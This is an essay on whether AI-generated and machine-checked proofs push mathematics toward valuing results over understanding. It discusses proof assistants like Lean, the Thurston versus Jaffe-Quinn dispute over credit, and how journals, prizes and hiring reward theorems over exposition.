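# Whether AI That Checks or Produces Proofs Makes Mathematics Value Results over Understanding

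## What a proof is for, and what a computer check adds

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. For most of history, mathematicians wrote proofs for one another in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and checked them by reading. Programs called *proof assistants* can now check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write proofs, including proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. A theorem can therefore become established even if few people, or none, have followed its proof. Critics fear that this will push mathematics further towards valuing *results* (theorems established as true) over *understanding* (a grasp of why they are true). Others expect the reverse, or see no harm in it.

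The dispute exists because a proof makes a statement certain and can also show why it holds. Aristotle already separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) recounts. Mathematicians still publish new proofs of old theorems, though these add little or no certainty. In *Explanation in Mathematics*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro quotes the number theorist Fernando Gouvêa, who says that people who reprove a theorem want to know why it is true. William Farmer's *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network* (2018) lists eight purposes of proof, including discovery, learning and beauty. A computer check separates certainty from explanation because it can confirm that a statement holds without showing why.

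### One theorem, two proofs

D'Alessandro compares two proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, the first three add up to 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, or 3².

One of them works by induction, which proves a claim for every whole number by showing that it holds for 1 and that it passes from each number to the next. For n = 1 the claim is 1 = 1². Now suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, so the new total is

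n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

which is the claim for n + 1. The theorem therefore holds for 1, hence for 2, hence for 3, and so on without end.

A reader who checks the algebra can be as sure of the theorem as of anything in mathematics. But the reader needed to know the formula n² before starting, and D'Alessandro judges that rearranging the symbols gives no clue why sums of odd numbers should be related to squares.

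The other proof is a picture. Start with a single dot, a square of side 1. Put three dots round it in the shape of an L, and the square has side 2. Five more dots make side 3. Below, a digit stands for each dot and gives the stage at which it arrived:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

To grow an n-by-n square of dots by one, you need n dots along one side, n along the adjacent side and one in the corner, which makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. The reader can now see that the odd numbers are the sizes of the borders that turn each square into the next, and could have discovered the formula this way without already knowing it. The same idea works for cubes. A layer wrapped round three faces of an n-by-n-by-n cube has 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks, so the numbers 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on add up to cubes. The picture gives less certainty, because it has only four stages and the reader has to see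 that the thousandth follows the same pattern.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the border of dots and the induction step represent the same equation, and someone who reads 2n + 1 as "two sides and a corner" can get the picture out of the algebra. Philosophers disagree about whether inductive proofs in general explain their results. James Robert Brown holds that they typically do, because the step from n to n + 1 is what best characterizes the whole numbers. Marc Lange argues that they never do. He reasons that an induction could just as well start at 5 and work both up and down, so if inductive proofs explained, the case of 5 would help to explain the case of 1 and vice versa, which is circular. Alan Baker replies that the two-way proof is more disjointed and may explain less, so that no circle arises.

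The two jobs can still be distinguished despite that dispute, provided there is some way to tell when a person has understood. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) proposes treating understanding as a set of abilities: justifying each step of a proof, finding the proof, and finding others like it. He notes that mathematicians sometimes verify an argument line by line and still feel that they have not fully understood it. By his test, the reader who gets from squares to cubes has understood more than the reader who can only confirm the algebra. The test is useful because understanding can then be observed, at least in principle, by asking people to explain a proof, adapt it or use its idea somewhere else.

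### What a proof assistant checks

An ordinary proof leaves a great deal out. Authors write "by the usual argument" and rely on readers to fill the gap. On what philosophers call the Standard View, such a proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) sets out this view in order to dispute it. *Formalization* is the process of turning an ordinary proof into a formal one.

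A computer-checked proof of the odd-number theorem would begin with the user defining a function S by two rules, S(0) = 0 and S(n + 1) = S(n) + (2n + 1), so that S(n) is the sum of the first n odd numbers. The user then states formally that S(n) = n² for every natural number n, and writes a script of *tactics*, commands that each carry out one or more steps. Here the tactics would amount to doing induction on n, replacing S(n + 1) by its definition, replacing S(n) by n², and finishing the algebra. The proof assistant uses the script to build a complete derivation in which every step applies a fixed rule, and a comparatively small program called the *kernel* checks it. The check fails if a step does not follow or if someone applies a theorem where it does not fit.

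In harder mathematics, a formal proof can require the writer to spell out much that an ordinary paper leaves unstated. The statistician Pietro Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, gives the example of "by dominated convergence", a phrase that a statistics paper can use without elaboration. In a formal proof, the writer must establish four things separately: each function in the sequence is measurable, some other function with a finite integral exists, that function bounds them all, and the sequence converges.

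The reliability of a computer check depends on the kernel, the part of the system that checks each finished proof. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, written for a teaching system, explains why the kernel is kept separate. The search for a proof can be very inefficient and the simplifying routines can contain bugs, but neither can create a theorem unless the kernel accepts it. The size of this trusted part varies by system. Van Doorn (2025), in a rough estimate on a users' forum, put the kernel of Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians now use most, at about 20,000 lines of code. He put independent checkers for Lean at 6,000 to 8,000.

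Lean's users share a library, Mathlib, so they don't have to rebuild calculus before proving something about it. *TheoremGraph* (2026) counted about 351,000 declarations, mostly definitions and theorems, in several successive versions of Mathlib combined. People must still review every contribution. *Growing Mathlib* (2025), an account of the library's upkeep, describes this review as a way to keep the collection coherent and teach newcomers, neither of which a kernel can do.

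According to Coretto, a passed check establishes that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, given the library and the axioms. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, shows that a user who adds a false axiom can get Lean to accept a proof that 2 = 5. A simple command lists the axioms behind any theorem, so others can check for false ones. The manual's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter procedure for code that might exploit a weakness in the system, including AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed. A separate tool compares the theorem with a trusted version of the statement and checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

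Within these limits, the guarantee is very useful. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, worked out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, some 22 million questions in all. They could take contributions from many volunteers and automated programs because Lean checked each one, which no team of human moderators could have done.

But a kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the user in the odd-number example had typed "for every natural number n less than 0, S(n) = n³". No natural number is less than 0, so the statement is vacuously true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. Real mistakes are harder to spot. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) lists a missing hypothesis, a wrong encoding of a function and a weakened conclusion.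 The mistake can also be in a definition that the statement depends on, so someone has to read every such definition as well as the statement itself. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of something labelled integer multiplication that is actually something else.

A passed check also doesn't mean that the proof teaches anybody anything. The kernel would accept a thousand-line detour just as it would accept the short induction. Breaking an argument into elementary steps makes it checkable by machine, but Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025) point out in *Thinking Machines* that it can also make the argument too long for a person to survey. Writing a formal proof, however, can teach the person who writes it. Coretto reports learning more about familiar results by formalizing five of them than from any derivation by hand, because every assumption had to be written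 down. That is one author's experience, and the benefit presumably goes to whoever does the formalizing.

### Where AI comes in

AI systems increasingly translate statements and their proofs from prose into formal code, a process called *autoformalization*. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, notes in Asterisk that the translated statements are not always the intended ones, an error that a kernel cannot catch.

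A proof assistant applies fixed rules and gives the same result on the same proof every time. It is separate from the AI system, which proposes derivations. If the proof assistant rejects a derivation, the AI system uses the error message to guide its next attempt, and this can repeat many times. The kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks each step, uses the same rules whether a person or a program wrote the proof.

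An AI system's effect on understanding depends largely on whether it starts from an existing proof or an open problem. If it formalizes a published proof, mathematicians can already read the argument and perhaps draw on decades of lectures about it, and the check adds certainty to whatever understanding exists. If it finds a proof of an open problem, mathematicians can be certain that the result is true before they understand why, so the fear that results will crowd out understanding is mostly about new theorems.

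### Understanding, exposition and transparency

People who call a machine-made proof opaque may mean different things. They may mean that nobody understands it, in Avigad's sense of being able to do something with it. They may mean that the *exposition*, the writing or speech meant to explain it to others, is bad. Or they may mean that it lacks *transparency*, which covers both whether people can follow the proof and openness about how someone found it, including the tools, number of attempts, cost, and sources.

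Understanding mathematics, explaining it well and disclosing how it was produced do not always go together. Many mathematicians understand their subject deeply but explain it badly, and fluent writing has become a poor guide to whether the writer understands the mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, emphasizing the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal". Disclosure can also be thorough without explaining any mathematics. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) lists the jobs given to automated assistance, from searching sources to attempting proofs and drafting the manuscript. A reader learns from the list how the work was done, but nothing about three-manifolds. So a rule that forces companies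 to reveal their methods, or a model that writes pleasant prose, may be a good thing and still leave nobody understanding the theorem.

### What a shift in values would look like

If mathematics has come to value results more and understanding less, the change should show in how mathematicians allocate journal pages, prizes, jobs and their own time.

A shift towards valuing results over understanding would be easiest to see in journals. Editors would have moved that way if they accepted a checked formal proof without an argument that a reader could follow, and so would a field that stopped publishing surveys and new proofs of old theorems. Requiring an explanation as well as the check would be a move towards understanding. A large increase in new theorems would not be a sign of either, because output can grow while standards stay the same.

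Prizes and hiring are harder to interpret. Mathematicians' careers depend on which theorems they can prove, and how many, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*. Committees could keep that standard and reward whoever proves the most with a machine's help, or they could drop it. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, told the magazine that mathematicians will value problems less as they become easier to solve, and Mark Kisin of Harvard imagined a profession closer to an English department, whose members analyse AI proofs and teach them in seminars. If either prediction came true, prize citations and job advertisements would begin to name explanation as an achievement in its own right. Funding is another test, and Collas (2026) asks whether institutions will keep paying for the slow work of reaching a shared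 understanding, which they have never put a price on.

The main question for teaching is whether students still write proofs themselves. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta that understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty". If he is right, students who learn to state theorems and leave the proofs to software would graduate with fewer of the abilities that Avigad describes. They might graduate with more if they spent the saved hours analyzing machine proofs in detail.

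How mathematicians read proofs may be the most telling sign of a shift, and it is the hardest to observe. A mathematician can cite a theorem for its statement alone, or can take an idea from its proof and use it on another problem. If later papers increasingly cited only the statements, and seminars stopped working through new proofs, results would be circulating without understanding. But long before AI, mathematicians relied on theorems whose proofs they had not read, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that there are papers with twenty authors that nobody fully understands. Likewise, a department that hires by counting theorems is evidence of a shift only if it used to hire differently.

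## What mathematicians were rewarded for before AI

Many people who worry about machine-made proofs also say that mathematics prized results over exposition long before AI. If they are right, a journal or department that ignores explanation today may only be carrying on as before. Most of the evidence is testimony from well-known mathematicians, but it also includes a few surveys, a large set of interviews with journal editors, and the record of prizes.

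The English number theorist G. H. Hardy made the harshest statement about exposition in his 1940 memoir, *A Mathematician's Apology*. He wrote that the scorn "of the men who make for the men who explain" was mostly justified, and called exposition work for second-rate minds. He included his own book in this judgment. He was in his sixties, and regarded writing about mathematics as a confession of weakness by someone who could no longer do it.

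In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), who left research to found a machine-learning company, quotes Hardy for the purest expression of what he calls the honor code of mathematicians. Under this code, Bessis writes half in jest, "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He says mathematicians obey the code in public, though they complain about it in private.

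### The quarrel over credit

The fullest argument about these rewards appears in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried that mathematicians were starting to publish speculation as if they had proved it. They wrote that mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result, so when a famous person announces a theorem with an incomplete proof, whoever completes the proof is seen as merely filling in the details. If the famous person had called it a conjecture, whoever did the same work would have been credited with proving a theorem. Ambitious people therefore avoid the subject, and it becomes what Jaffe and Quinn called a "dead area". Their example was topology, which did not really develop until fifteen or twenty years after Henri Poincaré's founding paper of 1895. They proposed labeling speculation as speculation and reserving a major share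 of the credit for the people who prove it.

Another of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston, who had won the Fields Medal in 1982. Thurston had announced a theorem about the geometry of Haken manifolds, a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They wrote that he never fully published the proof, and that for many investigators the claim became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

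Thurston replied with *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He argued that the profession's emphasis on "theorem-credits" slowed progress in understanding. He compared it to judging footballers only by the goals they score, and said a theorem is wasted if nobody else learns it. He supported his argument with two episodes from his own career.

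Thurston had started as a graduate student with foliations, which divide a space into layers, roughly like the pages of a book. He soon proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settled which spaces admit a foliation, and he could prove things faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject. Mathematicians told him they were advising others to stay out of it because he was cleaning it up, and some said, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

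Thurston thought good questions remained. He blamed his papers, which recorded his conclusions in a conventional, formidable style and assumed a background that few readers had because the subject was so young. He also thought he had wrongly assumed that other people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to prove. Meanwhile, the work won him the American Mathematical Society's Veblen Prize in 1976, according to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019).

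Thurston worked differently on three-manifolds, spaces that look, close up, like ordinary three-dimensional space. He conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure and proved it for Haken manifolds, but spent most of his effort on the background. He wrote lecture notes that tried to convey how he thought, and mailed instalments every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts. He held back many theorems he knew how to prove, which left room for others to find and publish proofs. By 1994 many mathematicians had a working grasp of the subject, and it was thriving. The papers in which he set out substantial parts of his proof drew almost no response.

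The contrast is weak evidence about what keeps a field active. Thurston both explained more and claimed less the second time, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The subjects were also different, and he was better known by then. Jaffe and Quinn described this second episode as a roadblock, and Thurston's account of his readers' letters gives them some support. Readers found the notes beautiful, but wrote that a seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

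In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn told Thurston to be careful about extrapolating from his own extraordinary powers. A mathematician far from the main centres, or a generation later, cannot ask the experts and must rely on the literature. They granted that traditional papers are a poor way to introduce a subject, but called them "the whetstones which give the final edge to mastery".

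Yet the two sides described nearly the same problem. Jaffe and Quinn thought that a claimed theorem with an incomplete proof drives people away because the credit has already been taken. Thurston thought that fully proved theorems had helped drive people away from foliations. Bessis describes a third case, for which he blames himself. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of his final conference talk, and never wrote out the proof. He hoped that a younger mathematician would take it up, but later concluded that claiming the result had removed anyone's reason to do so.

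### Definitions that earned nothing, and a theorem that did

Bessis also thinks that his reputation rests on the wrong work. In one preprint he introduced new definitions in Garside theory, a specialized branch of algebra. Once he had them, he says, the main theorem was shockingly easy to prove. But a full account would have needed hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries, and he never submitted the preprint to a journal. In another preprint he used one of the definitions to settle a classical problem in his field, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, which says, roughly, that the loops in certain spaces determine their shape up to continuous deformation. That result permanently raised his standing. He describes himself as solver of the conjecture as "a social parasite" on the better mathematician he was when he made the definitions.

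Bessis never submitted the preprint containing the definitions to a journal because he expected to gain more from the other preprint. The story is therefore weaker evidence about journals than it seems. Other mathematicians found the definitions useful, citing the unpublished preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book on Garside theory uses its language. Bessis also benefited from the definitions indirectly, since he needed one of them to prove the theorem.

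### What famous witnesses can establish

People now quote Thurston's essay whenever this subject comes up, usually without mentioning the quarrel. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was defending the integrity of his own mathematics. It also cites Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor's warning, in "As Thurston says?", against telling the story of mathematics through famous names, and acknowledges that it has just done so.

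Testimony like this can show that an attitude existed and that able people felt bound by it. It can also describe a mechanism closely enough for others to look for it elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how common the attitude was, because Hardy's scorn tells us only about Hardy and perhaps his circle. Prize winners saw the competition for hard theorems at its fiercest and could criticize it safely. Thurston acknowledged this two years before his death, when people on the forum MathOverflow thanked him for writing that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". He answered that he no longer had reason to fear how others would judge him. A junior mathematician who agreed might have kept quiet, and one who was content with the system had little reason to write an essay about it.

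A less prominent mathematician, a professor who commented on Bessis's essay and regards teaching as an essential part of the job, wrote that colleagues, including some very good ones, did not seem to cling to any such code. The commenter wondered whether this was because they were not trying to settle age-old conjectures. The code may therefore describe elite research better than the profession as a whole. The famous mathematicians' accounts of credit deserve more trust, because Thurston had every reason to disagree with Jaffe and Quinn but largely did not.

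### Pay, promotion and prizes

In the early 1990s the Joint Policy Board for Mathematics, which represented three American mathematical societies, studied what departments rewarded. The National Science Foundation, which funded the work, said one reason was that numerous reports had identified the reward system as a key to reforming mathematics teaching. For the main stage, the National Science Foundation (1992) provided $216,612 for case studies and a survey of about 3,000 departments. The board published its report, *Recognition and Rewards in the Mathematical Sciences*, in 1994.

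Lionel Lewis reports in *Defining Merit* that most of the 476 department chairs and 1,008 faculty members who answered the survey agreed that research should count for more than anything else in merit raises, the pay increases that departments give for good performance. This suggests that mathematicians on the whole endorsed the priority and were not merely putting up with it. But the survey compared research with teaching and other duties, which is not quite the comparison that critics of the culture have in mind. A new definition or a simpler proof of an old theorem also counts as research, so a department could reward research above all and still value the kind that explains.

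The complaint extended beyond mathematics. *Nation's College Teachers Fed Up With the Need to 'Publish or Perish'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported on a national survey of college teachers and on a speech in which the education expert Ernest Boyer urged university trustees to start valuing teaching as highly as research. Some of what mathematicians describe as their own honor code may be common practice at research universities.

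Allison Henrich, a mathematician at Seattle University, asks in *How (Not) to Communicate Mathematics* why so few authors write clearly. She argues that clear writing takes much more thought, and that an author who needs tenure in two years cannot spend several extra months on it, because a journal may take two years or more to review the paper. She also suspects that many authors fear, without quite realizing it, that accessible work will look trivial. Referees who let bad exposition pass reinforce the impression that impenetrable writing must contain good research. Henrich writes as an insider and offers no data, but the conflict between tenure deadlines and review times is hard to dispute.

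The Mathematical Association of America has awarded the Chauvenet Prize for an outstanding expository article since 1925. Wikipedia's *Chauvenet Prize* calls it the highest award for mathematical exposition. It pays $1,000, while solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions, pays $1 million. This comparison is crude, because those problems are exceptional and few mathematicians work for prize money. It would be better to compare how much each kind of prize helps someone get a job, but nobody seems to have done that.

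### What editors and referees looked for

Journals offer more direct evidence, since editors have to choose between papers. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals, nine each from what they judged to be the top, middle and lower levels. Thirteen replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, the editors gave these average scores to four of a referee's tasks:

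| Referee's task | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Estimating how new the results are | 4.7 |
| Checking that they are correct | 4.5 |
| Judging whether the paper is interesting | 4.3 |
| Judging whether it is well written | 3.5 |

Thirteen replies are too few to support fine distinctions, and 3.5 is still above the middle of the scale. But the order agrees with the three questions that Hardy's collaborator J. E. Littlewood said a referee should answer: is it new, is it correct, and is it surprising? None of them is about whether a reader can follow the paper. One editor wrote that the journal tries to improve the writing during refereeing, and that it will publish enlightening new proofs of important old theorems only "in exceptional cases". A future shortage of such papers at that journal would therefore not be a sign of change.

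Even correctness rested partly on trust. Of eleven editors asked how thoroughly a referee should check proofs, six said every proof should be checked in detail and five said checking some was enough. On average, they guessed that only about half of referees did the job well. The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen, who later interviewed editors about checking, reports in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that mathematicians value refereeing because it "adds a bit of certainty".

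Greiffenhagen's other study of those interviews, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023), shows how top journals pick papers. He spoke to 95 people, 87 of them editors, and collected 120 "quick opinions". Top journals began asking for these in the early 2000s, when submissions had outgrown the supply of willing referees. An editor sends the paper to a senior expert, who says whether the results are important enough for the journal. Someone else, often a younger mathematician, checks the proofs only if the expert's answer is favourable. One editor expected the expert to spend one to five minutes on the paper.

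Another editor asked whether the results deserved publication "assuming that all the proofs are correct and clearly written". Under that assumption, an author gains nothing at this stage by making the proofs easy to follow. A clear introduction may help, since it is often the only part the expert reads. Editors also treated a paper's level as fixed. Referees might later ask for clarifications, but Greiffenhagen found little sign that anyone thought revisions could make a paper more significant.

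These judgments affect careers. When Greiffenhagen asked what journals are for, the most common answer was that people need them for jobs and promotion. One editor said that the most prestigious journals will publish only papers that solve a major open problem.

The study covers the upper end of the profession better than the rest, since 70 of the 111 journals the editors discussed were in the top quarter of a standard ranking. When requesting quick opinions, editors sometimes asked about the importance of the methods as well as the results, and some experts praised a method of proof. A new method can be a large part of what a paper teaches. The interviews are therefore good evidence that top journals put importance ahead of clarity, but weaker evidence that they put results ahead of understanding.

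In a survey about their reading habits, mathematicians said that they commonly read published proofs more for insight than to check that they are correct, looking for the main ideas and trying out steps on examples. But Geist and colleagues note that many also use theorems from the literature without reading the proofs, trusting the experts even when they themselves lack the background to follow the argument.

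### Can the institutions complain?

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration criticizing AI companies, which argued in part that mathematics is about understanding and not the production of answers. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees about understanding, but he writes that universities judged postdocs by their publication lists, departments counted papers and citations, and journals competed for results. He finds it strange that a profession would reward output for decades and then object that machines produce so much. He would have liked the medallists to demand changes in how mathematics rewards its own members.

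Collas makes a similar charge from inside the profession. He says that publication counts and impact factors, which rank journals by how often they are cited, stopped measuring what they used to track after people made them targets. This is an example of Goodhart's law.

Mathematicians could win prestigious awards without publishing many papers. The American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) looked at 40 young mathematicians who had won Sloan Fellowships, a sought-after American research award. Over the five years before the award, 70% of them had published an average of two articles a year or fewer. So had half of the 22 mathematicians who won Guggenheim Fellowships, which usually go to more established people. The society concluded that quality matters more than rate. It was writing for scholars in other fields, who might otherwise think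 mathematicians unproductive, and award winners are not typical. Still, people who only counted papers would not have picked these winners. Greiffenhagen's editors were also very critical of impact factors, and he suggests that mathematicians are more obsessed with status than with metrics.

Written rules can leave room for judgment too. In its *PTR research criteria* (2024), the University of Florida's mathematics department says that it considers publication in high-quality outlets when reviewing tenured faculty, but that it will weigh qualitative factors and that no single outcome is normally decisive.

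Doğan's argument holds in a modified form. Whether a committee counts ten papers or admires one great theorem, it is rewarding results, and AI systems can now produce both. But the argument doesn't show that the medallists are wrong. A profession may have set up bad incentives and still be right to object when someone with far greater resources exploits them. An incentive that did modest harm when each theorem took a person months or years of thought could also do more harm when theorems take little effort. Doğan's argument is strongest on the remedy, since mathematicians control their own hiring and journals but not the companies.

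### Explanation that did win respect

Not all mathematicians shared Hardy's view that explaining mathematics is work for second-rate minds. From the 1930s a group of mostly French mathematicians, writing under the shared name Nicolas Bourbaki, reorganized large parts of existing mathematics into a treatise of many volumes. Their seminar in Paris became a place where mathematicians explain other people's recent work. The founders included André Weil, one of the leading number theorists of the century, so nobody could dismiss the project as second-rate. But most members had made their names with their own theorems, and the shared pseudonym gave no individual credit for the volumes. The books are also dense, and mathematicians still disagree about how well they explain the mathematics.

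Survey articles, which gather and explain what others have found, can reach more readers than most research papers. Henrich's example is Joe Gallian's survey of graph labeling, a topic in combinatorics. Gallian first published it in 1997 and had revised it through 24 editions by the end of 2021. When Henrich wrote, it had 4,460 citations and was his most-cited paper. This shows that mathematicians use such work heavily when someone writes it, but it is unclear from the citations whether readers came for the explanations or the list of known results. One very successful survey also cannot show how an average survey affects its author's career.

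Bessis concedes that the honor code, by rewarding theorems, made judgments less arbitrary and helped protect mathematics from complacency and nepotism. A committee can establish whether someone has proved a conjecture, but a committee that rewards insight has more room to favour its friends. The code also rewarded ideas indirectly, because people could rarely settle a hard problem without inventing new concepts. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist known for creating new theories, has said that he cares most about definitions, and that finding them was much harder than giving the proofs in one of his papers. But he also holds that nobody finds the right definitions by pure thought, and that mathematicians need problems to see which concepts are missing. As long as the same person had to supply both the concept and the proof, rewarding the theorem usually meant rewarding the idea as well. Bessis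 thinks AI has broken that connection.

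## The case for dense technical writing

A mathematics paper that outsiders cannot read may still be well written for the specialists who will use it. Henrich suspected that referees sometimes mistake impenetrable prose for depth, and they probably do. But a paper can be hard to read because of careless writing, or because its subject is hard and it is meant for people who already know a great deal.

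In *How to Respond to Obscure Writing*, the mathematician C. E. Larson (2020) distinguishes difficult writing from obscure writing. Obscure writing uses undefined terms that specialists do not share, makes no claim that a reader can identify, or makes a new claim without an argument. A paper can avoid these faults and still take an expert a long time to read. Larson thinks that published mathematics is rarely obscure, because referees insist on definitions and arguments. That may be too optimistic, since the editors surveyed by Geist and colleagues guessed that only about half of referees did the job well.

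### Six words or 110

Mathematicians save space by naming a set of conditions and then using the name. For example, a standard theorem of topology, the branch of mathematics that studies shape and nearness, is that every compact Hausdorff space is normal. The table replaces each term with its definition, so the right-hand column states the whole theorem when read from top to bottom.

| Term | What it stands for |
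|---|---|
| space | Take a set of points and a family of its subsets, called open, that includes the empty set, the whole set, every union of its members and the overlap of any two of them. |
| Hausdorff | Suppose that for any two different points there are two open sets, one around each point, that do not overlap. |
| compact | Suppose also that whenever a collection of open sets covers the whole set, finitely many of them already cover it. |
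| normal | Call a subset closed if the points outside it form an open set. Then for any two closed subsets that do not overlap there are two open sets, one around each subset, that do not overlap. |

The long version uses 110 words in place of six. A student who has never met the terms needs it, because with only the short version they would have to find a textbook. A topologist takes longer to read the long version, and has to recognise the familiar ideas in it and check that they are the standard ones.

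The names also help specialists recall how the conditions are used. Compactness lets a mathematician replace infinitely many choices with finitely many, which is the main step in the proof. The proof starts with two closed sets A and B that do not overlap, and a point a in A. For each point of B, the Hausdorff condition gives an open set around that point and another around a that do not overlap. The sets around the points of B, together with the region outside B, which is open because B is closed, cover the whole space. By compactness, finitely many of the sets around points of B are enough to cover B. Because there are only finitely many matching sets around a, their intersection is open, and it does not overlap the sets covering B. Repeating this for every point of A and using compactness again gives open sets around A and B that do not overlap. Many topologists could reconstruct this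 proof from the six-word statement, while a newcomer might not know where to start even with the 110-word version.

A definition can use names that were themselves defined earlier, so the savings multiply with each layer. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, compare this to ordinary numerals, where "100" means ten tens and replaces a hundred tally marks. For each entry in Mathlib, the shared Lean library, they counted the tokens (roughly, words and symbols) as written. They then counted the primitive symbols that would remain after replacing every name with its definition, and repeating this until no defined names were left. The typical entry as written stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens, even with hundreds of layers of definitions beneath it. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest entry reached about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

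So mathematicians cannot write without compression. The expanded lengths do exaggerate the reader's burden, because they count a definition every time its name appears, while a person learns it once. They also don't justify every way of shortening a text. The case for density is much stronger for using defined terms, which a reader can look up, than for leaving out steps, which the reader has to reinvent.

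### Precision, economy and useful friction

Technical notation lets authors state exactly what they mean. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, needed 40 words to spell out the full technical meaning of "P < 0.05", which scientists use to report that a result would be unlikely if chance alone were at work. But Fernandes also complains that scientists routinely misunderstand P values, and blames their training. The example therefore supports dense notation but also shows its risk, because people who cannot unpack a compact expression can still repeat it, and may not notice that they have lost its meaning.

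Fernandes makes a better argument using Richard Feynman's popular book on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Feynman explained the theory without the mathematics, and readers could follow him, but his explanation would never enable them to work in the field. Avigad judges understanding by what a person can do with a piece of mathematics. By that standard, an easy explanation may give readers a pleasant sense of the subject but few of the abilities that count as understanding it. The technical language is part of what they would need to learn.

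Short papers also save experts time. Mike Shulman (2017), in *On Writing Short Papers*, counted 13 of his own papers that ran to 70 pages or more, and admitted that he would rather read short ones. He thinks short papers are more likely to be read and get through refereeing faster. He advises writing everything out and then cutting. He calls omitting or sketching proofs his most controversial suggestion, since a step that seems straightforward to the author may not seem so to anyone else. His ideal paper would let readers click on a proof to expand it, perhaps through several levels of detail.

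The third defence is that readers can learn from difficulty. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the hard parts of a human-written proof usually keep some "natural friction", such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation, or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times. Readers can see from these where to slow down. Tao contrasts them with typos and clumsy phrasing, which are useless friction. He fears that AI systems remove both kinds and present routine and difficult steps as equally easy, leaving text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

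Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, a Fields medallist known for difficult technical work. He reproduces a page of it covered in notes by his "much younger (and very frustrated) self". He struggled through such papers until he understood how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out.

One future Fields medallist's success with Bourgain's papers does not show that hard papers teach most people, because the readers who gave up left no annotated pages for comparison. Tao's argument also supports terse writing less than it first seems to, because he is defending a visible record of where the author struggled. An apologetic remark or an extra lemma can provide that record, but it makes the paper longer, and an author who cuts ruthlessly may remove it. Both a very terse human paper and a very smooth machine-written one can lack such a record.

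### Readers from the next field

In May 2011 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which covers all the sciences, put a picture of three interlocked rings on its cover. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne liked the picture and turned to the paper it illustrated, on four-dimensional topology. In *Math argot* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), he wrote that the abstract "might as well be written in Martian" and wondered whether mathematicians found biology abstracts just as bad.

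Several readers of the blog said that they found biology papers heavy with technical language too, and one posted a biology abstract full of abbreviations as an example. Another had taken graduate courses in both of the relevant branches of mathematics and still did not find the topology abstract entirely clear. A mathematician who also found biology papers technical did not object to this, and told Coyne that biologists write for experts and "can't start from scratch every time". A co-author of the topology paper commented that they had tried to make the introduction readable for non-specialists but had followed the mathematical custom of putting the technical contents in the abstract. After seeing the reaction, the co-author thought that the abstract should have been less technical too. Readers of a topology journal might have had no trouble with the same abstract.

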